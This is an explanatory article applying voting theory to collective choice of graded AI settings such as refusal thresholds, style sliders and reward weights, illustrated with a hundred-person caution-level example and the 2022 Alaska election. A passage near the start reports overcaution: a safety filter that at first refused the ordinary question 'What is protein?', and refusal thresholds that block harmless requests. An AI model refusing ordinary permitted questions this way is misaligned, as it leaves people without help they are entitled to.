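# Combining many people's preferences over graded AI behaviour settings

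## Graded settings, ideal points and the rules for counting votes

Many features of an AI system's behaviour are graded settings, meaning that they can take any value on a scale. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can refuse more or fewer requests, write more warmly or more drily, and give more or less weight to avoiding harm when that conflicts with being useful. People disagree about the right values, so when the same value has to apply to everyone, some rule must combine their preferences into a single setting.

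Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The field goes back to an eighteenth-century dispute between the Frenchmen Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued for different winners from the same rankings. The dispute is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

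People can disagree about practical settings in AI systems, such as how strict a safety filter should be. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that passed suspicious requests on to a weaker model. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, reported that the question "What is protein?" was at first enough to trigger them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* later described tuning such filters to avoid both false alarms and missed harmful requests. For any given filter, a stricter cut-off lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones, so a biology student and a biosecurity officer would probably choose different cut-offs.

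### How a chosen value takes effect

A refusal threshold is a simple example of a graded setting. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, built one into a version of Llama 3, an openly available model. They put one marker before every refusal in the training examples and a different marker before every ordinary answer. The trained model starts each reply by computing a probability for the refusal marker, which estimates how likely the request is to call for a refusal. An operator picks a threshold T between 0 and 1. If the probability exceeds T, the reply opens with the refusal marker, and a refusal usually follows. Raising T leads to fewer refusals, and the operator can change it without retraining the model.

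Neither end of that scale suits everyone. Jain and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 requests that a model should refuse and 379 that it should answer, and as they changed the threshold T, correct and mistaken refusals rose and fell together. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model rejects the premise at a low threshold and points out that H. G. Wells wrote the book, but at a high threshold it answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

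Commercial versions tend to be coarser. Google's *Safety settings* let developers who build on its Gemini models choose among four levels for each category of harm, from no filter to one that blocks anything with even a low probability of being unsafe. The levels are based on the probability that content is unsafe, not its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be rated more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many readers would find the slashing worse. Two people can therefore agree on a level and still want it to do different things.

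Style scales are more familiar. Since December 2025 ChatGPT's users have been able to ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji and formatting, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows sample replies for each direction. The obvious way to put a finer value into effect is to write it into the instructions, for example "formality: 2/7". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, tried something more direct. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Their software computes these probabilities twice, with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone", and multiplies the difference by a number λ:

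log p(λ) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, at λ = 1 it has its ordinary effect, and larger values exaggerate it. The user sees a slider with seven stops, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how far the style moved when the requested value went up by one point on a seven-point scale. Ideally, it would also move by one point. Their method moved it by 0.61 on average, and the written instruction moved it by only 0.32. Another language model did the rating, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. So if a group votes to raise formality from 4 to 6 and the developer simply writes the new number into the instructions, the group can expect a rise of about 0.6 points instead of two.

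The third kind of setting enters during training. Developers often train a model against a reward model, a function, learned from human judgments, that scores AI outputs. Where they care about several features of an output, they need reward weights, a list of numbers saying how much each feature counts in the score. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) has a typical two-feature case, in which training maximises

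w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

and the researchers vary w between runs to trace the trade-off. With two features, w is a graded setting like any other. Its effect on behaviour is indirect, though. Training changes a model in many small steps, and a step that improves helpfulness may worsen harmlessness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, argue that a known method for resolving such conflicts can overshoot towards the objective with the smaller weight, against the wishes of whoever chose the weights. They cap each objective's share in the correction at its chosen weight.

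The three kinds differ in whom they affect. If a provider lets each user choose a personal style, nobody needs to vote on it. A reward weight is built into the model, so it is the same for all of that model's users. Defaults are also shared to some extent, as are limits that a provider does not let anyone change. A collective decision is hard to avoid for these shared settings.

### Options, ballots and counting rules

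In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) separate several questions that AI developers tend to settle all at once. Apart from who gets a say, any procedure requires choosing which options to offer, what to ask people about them, and how to combine the answers.

The first is easy to overlook when the setting is a continuous scale. Someone has to decide whether people may name any value or must pick from a list, and which values go on the list. Google's four stops are such a list. If several values on a list are close together, people hardly distinguish them, and some counting rules work badly with these near-duplicates, which the literature calls approximate clones.

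People fill in a ballot, which can ask for one favourite, a full ranking, a set of acceptable options, a grade for each option or a number. Conitzer and colleagues want a ballot to be natural to fill in, informative about what people value, and usable for adjusting an AI system. An open comment box is natural and informative, but its answers are hard to use for adjusting a system.

The last choice is the counting rule. These are the main ones:

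- Under plurality, each person names one option and the most-named option wins.
- Under instant runoff (IRV), also known as ranked-choice voting, each person ranks the options. The count removes the option with the fewest first places, passes each of its ballots on to the next remaining option on that ballot, and repeats this until one option heads more than half of the ballots.
- Under the Borda count, each person ranks the options, and an option earns one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. The highest total wins.
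- Under approval voting, each person marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins.
- The mean applies when each person names a number. It is the sum of the numbers divided by the number of people.
- The median also works on named numbers. It is the one in the middle when they stand in order of size.

Means and medians can combine either the caution levels people name or the grades they give each option, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Grades measure how much people like an option, and a rule can elect the option with the highest mean grade (score voting) or the highest median grade (majority judgement). Named caution levels are positions on the scale, so their mean can be a level that nobody named.

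The voting rule can change the winner even when the options and ballots stay fixed. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three standard rules each elect a different option. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A over B by 12 votes to 11. Plurality elects B, with nine first places.

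Some procedures combine people's preferences without an explicit counting rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of outputs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that RLHF also merges conflicting judgments into one score.

### One hundred people and four caution levels

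Suppose one hundred people share an AI system and must choose a single caution level for it, on a scale from 0 (hardly ever refuses) to 10 (refuses at the slightest doubt). They can choose level 3, 4, 5 or 9. The people fall into four groups.

| Group | People | Ideal point | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 3 | 3, 4, 5, 9 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 4, 3, 5, 9 |
| C | 23 | 5 | 5, 4, 3, 9 |
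| D | 35 | 9 | 9, 5, 4, 3 |

A person's ideal point is the value they like best on the scale. Here every group's ideal point is one of the options, so it is also the group's first choice.

All four rankings are single-peaked, which means that a person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal point in either direction. The condition compares only settings on the same side of the ideal point, so Group B, whose ideal point is 4, can rank 3 and 5 in either order. A ranking of 3, 9, 4, 5 would break the condition because it puts 9 above 4 and 5, which lie between 9 and the ideal point of 3.

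It is natural to assume that people's preferences over a caution level are single-peaked, but the assumption can fail. Someone might prefer both ends of the scale to the middle because they think a half-cautious system hedges too much to be helpful and still doesn't protect anyone.

The choice of scale can also cause problems. Some developers adjust behaviour by steering, which means shifting a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that stronger steering does not always increase the intended effect, and that too much ruins the model's performance. A person who favours one degree of bluntness could therefore find it at two different steering strengths. It seems safer to have people vote on a measured behaviour, such as the share of borderline requests that the system refuses, and let engineers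 find the internal setting that produces it.

### The median voter theorem

A majority-preferred option, usually called a Condorcet winner, beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. There can be at most one, since two such options would each have to beat the other. There may also be none. Among the 23 voters above, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so none of the three beats both of the others.

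Such circles do not arise when the options lie on a single scale and everyone's preferences are single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median person's favourite then wins every head-to-head vote, a result that Vlek sets out in *Duncan Black*.

We can prove this by lining people up by their favourite among the options on offer, from lowest to highest, and calling the middle person's favourite x. Everyone whose favourite is x or lower prefers x to any higher option y, because y lies further from their favourite on the same side. That includes the middle person and everybody below them in the line, who make up more than half, so x beats y. For the same reason, the middle person and everybody above them prefer x to any lower option, so x beats every other option.

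With an even number of people, two are in the middle. If they have the same favourite setting, the argument still holds. Otherwise, a head-to-head vote may end in a tie.

In the caution example, groups A and B fill the first 42 places in the line and group C the next 23, so the 50th and 51st people both favour level 5. The votes agree with the proof. Groups A, B and C prefer level 5 to level 9 by 65 to 35, and groups C and D prefer it to level 4 and to level 3, by 58 to 42 each time. Level 5 is the majority-preferred option, although only 23 people put it first.

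Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the theorem does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension, as they would if people voted on caution and bluntness together. They do show a weaker result: under certain conditions, the mean voter's favourite cannot be defeated if a challenger needs a 64 per cent majority to win.

The theorem also doesn't show that the majority-preferred option ought to win. Head-to-head votes ignore how much people care. The 42 people who prefer level 4 to level 5 may mind a great deal, and the 58 on the other side hardly at all. Borda's objection was about the size of the margins. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with 21 voters and four options, C beats each rival, but B loses to C by a single vote and beats D unanimously, and the Borda count puts B ahead by 44 points to 38. Whether such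 a B is the better choice is a question of fairness, which a proof can't settle. Still, if a majority preferred a particular alternative to the winner, they have a simple complaint that is hard to answer.

Here, a "minority winner" is a winning option that a majority of people like less than some other single option on offer. People also use the term more loosely for any winner with under half of the first choices, which covers far more cases. No caution level in the example is the first choice of more than 35 people, so any winner, including level 5, would be a minority winner in the looser sense. In the strict sense, level 5 is not a minority winner, but levels 3, 4 and 9 would be, since a majority prefers 5 to each of them. Level 9 would be the extreme case, because the same 65 people prefer every other level on offer to it.

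## Single-choice and ranked ballots when the options lie close together

If the hundred people in the caution example vote by plurality, all 35 people in group D vote for level 9. The other 65 split their votes among nearby levels, with 22 for level 3, 20 for level 4 and 23 for level 5. Level 9 wins, although all 65 would rather have any other level on the list.

Voting theorists call this vote splitting. Options that appeal to the same people take votes from one another, while an option with no close rival keeps all its supporters. The organisers can therefore make any of the four levels win by choosing which ones to list, even if none of the hundred people change their minds. If they leave out level 3, group A moves to level 4, which wins with 42 votes. If they leave out level 4, group B moves to level 3, which also wins with 42. If they list only levels 5 and 9, level 5 wins by 65 to 35.

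### How crowding costs votes

Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, study a simple model in which these losses are easy to calculate. The scale runs from 0 to 1, people's ideal points lie evenly along it, and everyone prefers whichever option is nearest. The border between two neighbouring options' supporters then falls halfway between the options. An option with a neighbour on each side collects the voters in half the gap to its left and half the gap to its right, so

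share of votes = (position of right neighbour − position of left neighbour) / 2

When an option lies between two others, its vote share depends only on their positions. If it moves to the right, it gains exactly as many votes on that side as it loses on the other. An option between two near-duplicates therefore gets almost no votes, however good a compromise it is. The lowest and highest options also get the votes of everyone whose preferred setting lies beyond them.

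In one example, the options are at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85. The option at 0.3 gets only 10 per cent of the votes because its neighbours are just 0.2 apart. The options at 0.2 and 0.4 get 25 and 27.5 per cent. The option at 0.85 has no close neighbour and wins with 37.5 per cent, although 62.5 per cent of people are nearer to 0.4 than to 0.85.

Longer lists don't fix this. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, whatever options are already on the list, adding enough others can make plurality elect any option that isn't at the very end of the scale. The additions sit so close to the rivals that each rival gets only a small share of the vote. One addition can be enough. Between options at 0.15 and 0.75, the higher one wins with 55 per cent. Adding another at 0.85 takes 20 points from 0.75, so 0.15 wins with 45 per cent. Someone who wants a very permissive system could therefore gain by proposing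 a second strict setting. If very many options are placed on the scale at random, the plurality winner is about equally likely to come from any part of it, including the ends.

### Instant runoff and the squeeze on central options

IRV is meant to solve vote splitting by moving the ballots of a removed option's supporters to their next choice. In the caution example, it removes level 4 first, which has only 20 first places. Group B's ballots move to level 3, which now has 42. Level 5, with 23, is removed next. Group C's second choice was level 4, which has already been removed, so their ballots also go to level 3, which beats level 9 by 65 to 35.

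IRV avoids level 9 but selects level 3, which is also a minority winner. People prefer level 4 to level 3 by 78 to 22, and level 5 to level 3 by 58 to 42.

The people in group D ranked level 9 first and got level 3, their last choice. Level 5 would have won at once with 58 first places if they had ranked it first, or if level 9 had not been on the list. A losing option that changes the winner by being on the ballot is called a spoiler. Here the spoiler is level 9, which loses to each of the other levels head to head.

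Level 5 loses because each round of IRV counts only first choices. Everyone in group D ranks it second, but those rankings don't count until level 9 is eliminated. People who want less caution put level 3 or 4 first. A central option can therefore be acceptable to nearly everyone and still be eliminated early, an effect known as the centre squeeze.

### What IRV guarantees on a scale

IRV does protect against winners at the far ends of the scale, at least when people's ideal points are spread evenly along it. In the example with options at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85, IRV eliminates 0.3 and then 0.2, and elects 0.4 with 62.5 per cent. More generally, Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if any option lies between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner does too.

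The proof shows that once only one option x remains between 1/6 and 5/6, x survives every later round. If x has rivals on both sides, its two neighbours are more than 4/6 apart, so by the formula above x has more than a third of the votes. At least three options are left, and they can't all have more than a third, so another option is eliminated. If all the rivals are on one side, x is nearer the middle than any of them and has more than half of the votes.

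Plurality offers no such protection for any range narrower than the full scale. If five options are placed on the scale at random, there is a 242 in 243 chance that at least one lands between 1/6 and 5/6, and IRV then can't elect an option outside that range.

Still, 1/6 to 5/6 is a wide range, about 1.7 to 8.3 on a caution scale from 0 to 10, and IRV can eliminate a central option within it. Suppose the options are levels 2, 5 and 8, and people's ideal points are again spread evenly along the scale. Level 5 is the first choice of 30 per cent, and levels 2 and 8 are the first choices of 35 per cent each, so IRV eliminates level 5, even though 65 per cent prefer it to level 2 and 65 per cent prefer it to level 8. The same construction shows that the theorem's range can't be any narrower.

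IRV is also not always more moderate than plurality. Tomlinson and colleagues show that, when people's ideal points are symmetrical about the middle, IRV's winner is never further from the centre than plurality's with up to four options, but can be with five or more. For example, suppose the options are at 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and people are again spread evenly. The two outermost options draw votes away from 0.2 and 0.8, so plurality elects 0.5 with 30 per cent. IRV eliminates the outermost options and transfers their votes to 0.2 and 0.8. This leaves 0.5 with the fewest votes, so it is eliminated next.

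Everything so far in this model depends on how people's ideal points are distributed. If they cluster towards the middle, the guarantee gets tighter: the protected range starts at the point with a sixth of the people below it and ends at the point with a sixth above it. If they cluster towards both ends, the range widens. Its lower limit is then

2 × (the position with a third of the people below it) − 1/2

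If people are spread evenly, the lower end of the guaranteed range is 1/6. If a third of them lie below 0.3, it is 0.1, so the range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the guarantee rules out little. There is no guarantee when a third of the people lie in the lowest quarter of the scale and another third in the highest quarter.

Beyond that point the effect reverses. If there is an option near enough to each end, IRV must elect one of those rather than a central option. For example, 40 per cent of people might have ideal points between 0 and 2 on the caution scale, 40 per cent between 8 and 10, and the rest in between, spread evenly within each range. With levels 1, 5 and 9 on offer, level 5 gets 13 per cent of first choices and is eliminated immediately, although about 57 per cent of people prefer it to level 1 and the same share prefer it to level 9. IRV therefore rules out a compromise for a group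 this divided, which probably needs one more than most groups do.

These theorems assume that people's preferences are distributed symmetrically. The preferences of the hundred people in the caution example aren't, so the exact limits don't apply to them. Tomlinson and colleagues expect less tidy versions of the guarantee to hold for asymmetric distributions.

The guarantee also depends on there being only one scale. In *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025), Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg prove that if people vote on two or more scales together, such as caution and bluntness, and their ideal points are spread evenly over a rectangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the only protected region is the whole space.

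The argument uses a chain of elections. The first list of options includes the exact centre, which no other point can beat head to head, but IRV can elect a different point. The next list includes that winner, and IRV can again elect a different point. The chain ends with a win for a corner, which can't beat any other point head to head. A protected region would have to contain the centre, every winner along the chain, and every point that can beat the corner, so it would have to contain every point.

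Some irregular shapes are exceptions. Tomlinson and colleagues construct a long strip with a large cluster of people at one end and a smaller cluster at the other, where IRV can't elect an option from the smaller end if there is any option elsewhere. But someone choosing a voting rule for several AI settings at once can't count on people's preferences having such a shape.

### Alaska, August 2022

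The squeeze also happens in real elections. In August 2022, Alaska held its first ranked-choice election to fill a vacant US House seat. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Begich stood between the other two politically.

Peltola had 75,799 first-choice votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810, so Begich was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,053 went to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, and 11,290 listed no other candidate. Peltola then won by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

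The state later released the individual ballots, and Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) used them to work out the head-to-head results in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*. Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. He was the majority-preferred candidate, but he came last in the first round. Clelland (2023) points out in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* that the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's supporters were never counted. Those second choices included 34,049 for Begich from voters who ranked Palin first.

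Calling Peltola a minority winner needs a small qualification, because 21,272 people ranked only Palin and their ballots don't show whether they preferred Begich or Peltola. The 87,859 who ranked Begich above Peltola are 52.5 per cent of those who expressed a preference between the two, but only 47 per cent of everyone who voted in the first round.

Palin played the same role as level 9 in the caution example. She lost to both opponents head to head, but without her Begich would have won. Graham-Squire and McCune also found that Peltola could have lost the seat by gaining support. If 6,000 of the people who ranked only Palin had put Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. If instead 6,000 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed at home, Begich would have beaten Peltola, whom they ranked last.

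Cases like this are rare. When Graham-Squire and McCune wrote, they knew of only one other American ranked-choice election in which a majority-preferred candidate lost, the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. They attribute the Alaskan result to a close race with unusual politics. It would be risky to assume that such cases would be as rare with graded settings. Politicians have reasons not to run against someone with nearly the same views, and parties often talk them out of it, but nothing similar discourages adding level 4 to a list that already has 3 and 5.

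### Counting the same rankings head to head

The rankings that led IRV to level 3 are also enough to find level 5. Each row here shows the votes a level gets head to head against each rival.

| | against 3 | against 4 | against 5 | against 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 3** | – | 22 | 42 | 65 | 129 |
| **Level 4** | 78 | – | 42 | 65 | 185 |
| **Level 5** | 58 | 58 | – | 65 | 181 |
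| **Level 9** | 35 | 35 | 35 | – | 105 |

Level 5 is the only level with more than 50 votes in every comparison. Rules that always elect such an option when one exists are called Condorcet methods. They differ only in what they do when majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. One such method, minimax, then elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Single-peaked preferences on one scale produce no cycles, and in the model of Tomlinson and colleagues every Condorcet method elects the option nearest to the median person.

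This answer relies on people filling in their whole ballot. Suppose 17 of the 35 members of group D write down only level 9. Their preference for level 5 over level 4 is then not counted, so level 4 beats level 5 by 42 to 41 and wins.

McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, tested how much this matters in political elections. They placed simulated voters on a left–right scale using a large American survey and ran 100,000 elections for each state, with randomly chosen voters as the candidates. In their polarised version with four candidates and complete rankings, the IRV winner was on average 0.142 from the median voter on a scale of length 1, which was 41 per cent further than the head-to-head winner's average of 0.101. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz had found a similar result in an earlier study.

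When voters left out candidates who were too far from them, as many real voters may do, those distances became 0.148 and 0.144. The gap almost closed, mainly because head-to-head counting got worse. Mistakes about where candidates stood made little difference.

McCune and colleagues don't know why people cast short ballots, and their cut-off distance was one modelling choice among several. In Michigan, when they shortened ballots at random instead, the IRV and head-to-head winners stayed further apart. Organisers of a vote on four caution levels could require complete rankings, but that would be a lot to ask of voters with forty levels.

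A second weakness is that people can rank dishonestly. Groups A and B, 42 people in total, prefer level 4 to level 5. If 24 of them pretend that level 5 is their last choice, it loses to level 9 by 59 to 41. The majorities now form a cycle in which 5 beats 4, 4 beats 9 and 9 beats 5. Minimax elects level 4 because its worst defeat, 58 to 42, is slightly narrower than level 5's. When the options lie on a scale, this trick is at least visible, because nobody with single-peaked preferences would rank the levels 3, 4, 9, 5.

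Choosing the majority-preferred option may also take some explaining. McCune and colleagues note that when there are three options and IRV passes over the majority-preferred one, that option always has the fewest first-place votes. They expect some of the public to object if it wins. In the caution example, the organisers would have to tell 35 people that a level with 23 first-place votes beat theirs.

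### Borda's arithmetic

The totals in the table's last column are the Borda scores, because each Borda point corresponds to one vote in a head-to-head comparison. Level 4 wins by 185 points to 181, although 58 people prefer level 5.

Level 4 leads only because level 3 is on the list. Level 4 gets 78 points against level 3, because everyone outside group A ranks it higher, while level 5 gets only 58 against level 3. Without level 3, both lose those points, and level 5 wins with 123 to level 4's 107 and level 9's 70. The winner changes even though nobody has changed their view of levels 4 and 5, and level 3 had no chance of winning.

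Removing level 9 instead makes level 5 the first choice of both groups C and D, which together have 58 people, an outright majority. But Borda still elects level 4, by 120 points to 116. The following table shows how much each rule's result depends on which levels are listed.

| Levels on offer | Plurality | IRV | Borda | Head to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4, 5, 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
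| 3, 5, 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5, 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Having near-duplicates hurts an option under plurality but can help it under Borda. Suppose someone in group D proposes three further levels, 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6. Everyone ranks them below level 9, but group D puts them directly after it and above 5, while the 65 people in the other groups rank them last. Each added level gives level 9 a point from all hundred ballots, but gives levels 3, 4 and 5 a point only from those 65. With all three added, level 9 wins with 405 points, against 380 for level 4 and 376 for level 5, even though 65 people like it less than 3, 4 or 5.

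*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that adding enough copies of a losing option can overturn any Borda lead, as long as at least one voter prefers the loser to the winner. This weakness matters beyond elections because fitting a reward model to many people's pooled comparisons can amount to using a Borda count without anyone having chosen to.

If nobody pads the list with extra options, Borda's winners tend to be quite central. McCune and colleagues ran a version of their simulation that combined short ballots, abstention and uncertainty about the candidates, again with four candidates and a polarised electorate. Borda's winners were the closest to the median voter on average in 21 states and Bucklin's in 29, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Bucklin voting counts first places, then adds second places, and so on until some option appears on more than half of the ballots.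 But a winner close to the median isn't always the option a majority prefers. In the caution example, Bucklin also elects level 4, which 65 people rank first or second, against 58 for level 5.

### Why protection against clones isn't enough

Independence of clones is a standard test in voting theory for the effects of duplicate options. Options are clones if no voter ranks another option between them. A rule passes if removing a clone never changes the result, except that a remaining clone may replace a removed winner. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, lists IRV among the few well-known rules that pass. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule, both Condorcet methods, also pass, while plurality and Borda fail.

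In the caution example, all hundred people rank levels 3, 4 and 5 together, either above level 9 or below it, so the three are clones. If only one of them were on the list, it would beat level 9 by 65 to 35. IRV satisfies independence of clones, so one of the three must also win when all of them are listed. The criterion doesn't determine which one, and IRV picks the level that loses to both of the others.

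On a finer scale, even this much protection can disappear. Someone with an ideal point of 5.1 who ranks the whole numbers from 0 to 10 by distance would list them as 5, 6, 4, 7, 3, 8, 2, 9, 1, 10, 0. The ranking alternates between the two sides of the ideal point, so 5 and 6 are the only neighbouring levels that appear next to each other. Adding half-points makes the levels more alike but doesn't turn them into clones, because clones depend on where the list has wider gaps, and an evenly spaced list has none.

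A rule that copes with clones can still fail when nearly everyone ranks two options together. Delemazure measures how close two options are to being clones by the share of voters who would have to leave for everyone remaining to rank them side by side. With four or more options, IRV, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule can all fail, no matter how small that share is. Here is his example for IRV, with 45 voters.

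| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | a, b, c, d |
| 10 | b, a, c, d |
| 10 | d, a, b, c |
| 11 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

All but four people rank a and b next to each other, and those four put d between them. With both a and b on the list, IRV eliminates d, which has ten first places, and a wins. If either a or b is left off, d becomes the first choice of two of those four people. It then has 12 first places to c's 11, so c is eliminated first, its ballots pass to d, and d wins by 23 to 22. A version with thousands of people would still need only four who rank d between a and b.

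The caution example shows a milder version of the problem. Eighty people rank levels 4 and 5 side by side, and only group B puts level 3 between them. Removing level 5 changes the IRV winner from 3 to 4.

Condorcet methods handle near-duplicates better when the options lie on a scale. If preferences are single-peaked, a majority-preferred option exists, ties aside. Condorcet methods elect that option, and removing any other option doesn't change its head-to-head victories. At least one of two near-duplicates can therefore always be removed without changing the result. Delemazure reaches the same conclusion. IRV lacks this guarantee because it doesn't always elect the majority-preferred option.

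These are worst cases, and IRV usually does better in practice. Delemazure examined 2,581 small votes in which five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written to sum up the group's views. The statements were often similar, and 36.5 per cent of the votes contained a pair of exact clones. When four of the five people ranked two statements next to each other, removing one of them left the result unchanged 85 per cent of the time under IRV and 83 per cent under Ranked Pairs, compared with 73 per cent under plurality and 71 per cent under Borda. For similarly close pairs in Scottish local elections, the figures were 94 per cent for IRV and Ranked Pairs and 84 per cent for plurality and Borda.

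IRV and Ranked Pairs are noticeably more robust to near-duplicates, but with AI-written options they still failed about one time in six. The test also doesn't measure whether the original winner was a good choice. If IRV kept electing level 3 as near-duplicates were added or removed, it would pass every time, even if level 3 was a poor choice.

### Which counts keep minority winners out

When majority preferences form a cycle, every option loses to some other option, so no rule can avoid a minority winner. When the options lie on a single scale and preferences are single-peaked, avoiding one is always possible, ties aside, but rules differ in how reliably they do so.

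Plurality can elect an option that would lose head to head against every other option, as it does with level 9, and near-duplicates make this more likely. It is safe only if there are two options or if more than half of the people share a first choice.

Clelland notes that IRV can't elect an option that loses head-to-head to every other, because the winner has to beat the last remaining rival. This rules out the worst outcome in the caution example. IRV can still produce minority winners, most likely when the list has several options near the centre or when groups cluster at both ends.

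Borda also can't elect an option that loses to every other option, since that option gets less than half of the votes in each comparison and its total falls below the average. But it's easy to get around this protection by adding options that the loser can beat. Level 9 won after levels 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6 were added. Borda is also the only one of these rules that can fail to elect the first choice of a majority.

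Head-to-head counting prevents minority winners, provided that people rank every option honestly. Ranked ballots make this possible but don't guarantee it, because the outcome also depends on how they are counted. An organiser who switches from plurality to IRV could still get a minority winner.

If preferences on a scale are single-peaked, organisers can find the median person's favourite from single-choice ballots, without rankings. In the caution example, that favourite is level 5. Plurality elects level 9 from the same ballots because it ignores the order of the levels.

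## Approval and score ballots

Under plurality, the members of group A have to choose between levels 3 and 4, although they like both far better than level 9. On an approval ballot, they can mark both. The result then depends on how far a level can be from people's ideal point before they stop approving it.

### Approval within a fixed tolerance

A simple model gives everyone a tolerance r and assumes that they approve every option within that distance of their ideal point. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) describes such a radius as a common assumption, though it lets the radius differ between voters. If r is the same for everyone and F(x) is the share of people whose ideal point is at or below x, then

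approval of x = F(x + r) − F(x − r)

This is the share of people inside a window that runs from r below x to r above it. (People exactly on the lower edge also approve x, so the count has to include them.) For the hundred people in the caution example, the totals are:

| Tolerance | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 9 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 20 | 23 | 35 | 9 |
| 1 | 42 | 65 | 43 | 35 | 4 |
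| 2 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 35 | tie of 3, 4 and 5 |
| 4 | 65 | 65 | 100 | 58 | 5 |
| 5 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 78 | tie of 4 and 5 |

At tolerance 6, everyone approves everything and the ballots contain no information.

With a very small tolerance, the level with the most people (here, level 9) wins, even if the majority are far from it. A larger tolerance also counts neighbouring groups, which helps options with people on both sides.

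If x moves slightly to the right, it gains the people at the window's right edge and loses those at its left edge, so the two edges are equally crowded at the best position. If the population is symmetrical with a single peak, that position is the centre, which is also the median. Any move away from it loses more people than it gains, because the population is thinner further from the centre. This holds for every tolerance, up to the point where several options have everyone's approval. *Approval with Runoff* (2022) reaches the same result for a triangular distribution and in simulations with 20,000 voters on a bell curve and 1,000 candidates, where the candidate closest to the centre always got the most approvals.

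In a lopsided population, a wide tolerance favours levels near the midpoint between the most extreme people rather than the median, because the midpoint is the first place to fall within everyone's tolerance as it widens. If the organisers add level 6 to the list and the tolerance is 3, all hundred people approve level 6, and no other level gets more than 65 approvals. Yet 65 people prefer level 5 to level 6, so level 6 is a minority winner in the strict sense even though everybody approves it.

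It's debatable whether that is a bad result. Level 5 would leave 35 people with a setting outside their tolerance, while level 6 would leave none. Rankings can't show this difference. Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, prove that under any rule based on rankings alone, the number of people who find the winner acceptable can fall short of the number for the most widely acceptable option by half the electorate. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule never do worse than that if there is a majority-preferred option. Plurality with four options can fall short by three quarters of the electorate, and IRV can do worse still.

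Approval can also elect a compromise that IRV eliminates. In the divided population from the previous section, with 40 per cent of people near each end of the caution scale, IRV eliminated level 5 and left levels 1 and 9. Under approval, level 5 wins, but only if the tolerance exceeds about 3.7.

### Near-duplicates and approval

In the model of Tomlinson and colleagues, an option's share of the plurality vote depends on where its neighbours are. The approval formula has no term for neighbours. If someone adds levels 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6, no other level gains or loses a mark. If the 65 people in groups A, B and C approve levels 3, 4 and 5, each of those levels keeps its 65 marks however many similar levels are added.

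The protection depends on how people fill in the ballot. At tolerance 0 everyone marks only a favourite, so approval is the same as plurality and the votes split as before. People may also mark only a favourite on purpose. A member of group A who marks both levels 3 and 4 has no say in which of the two wins, so someone who prefers level 3 might leave out level 4 to help it. If enough of the 65 mark only their favourite, level 9 wins.

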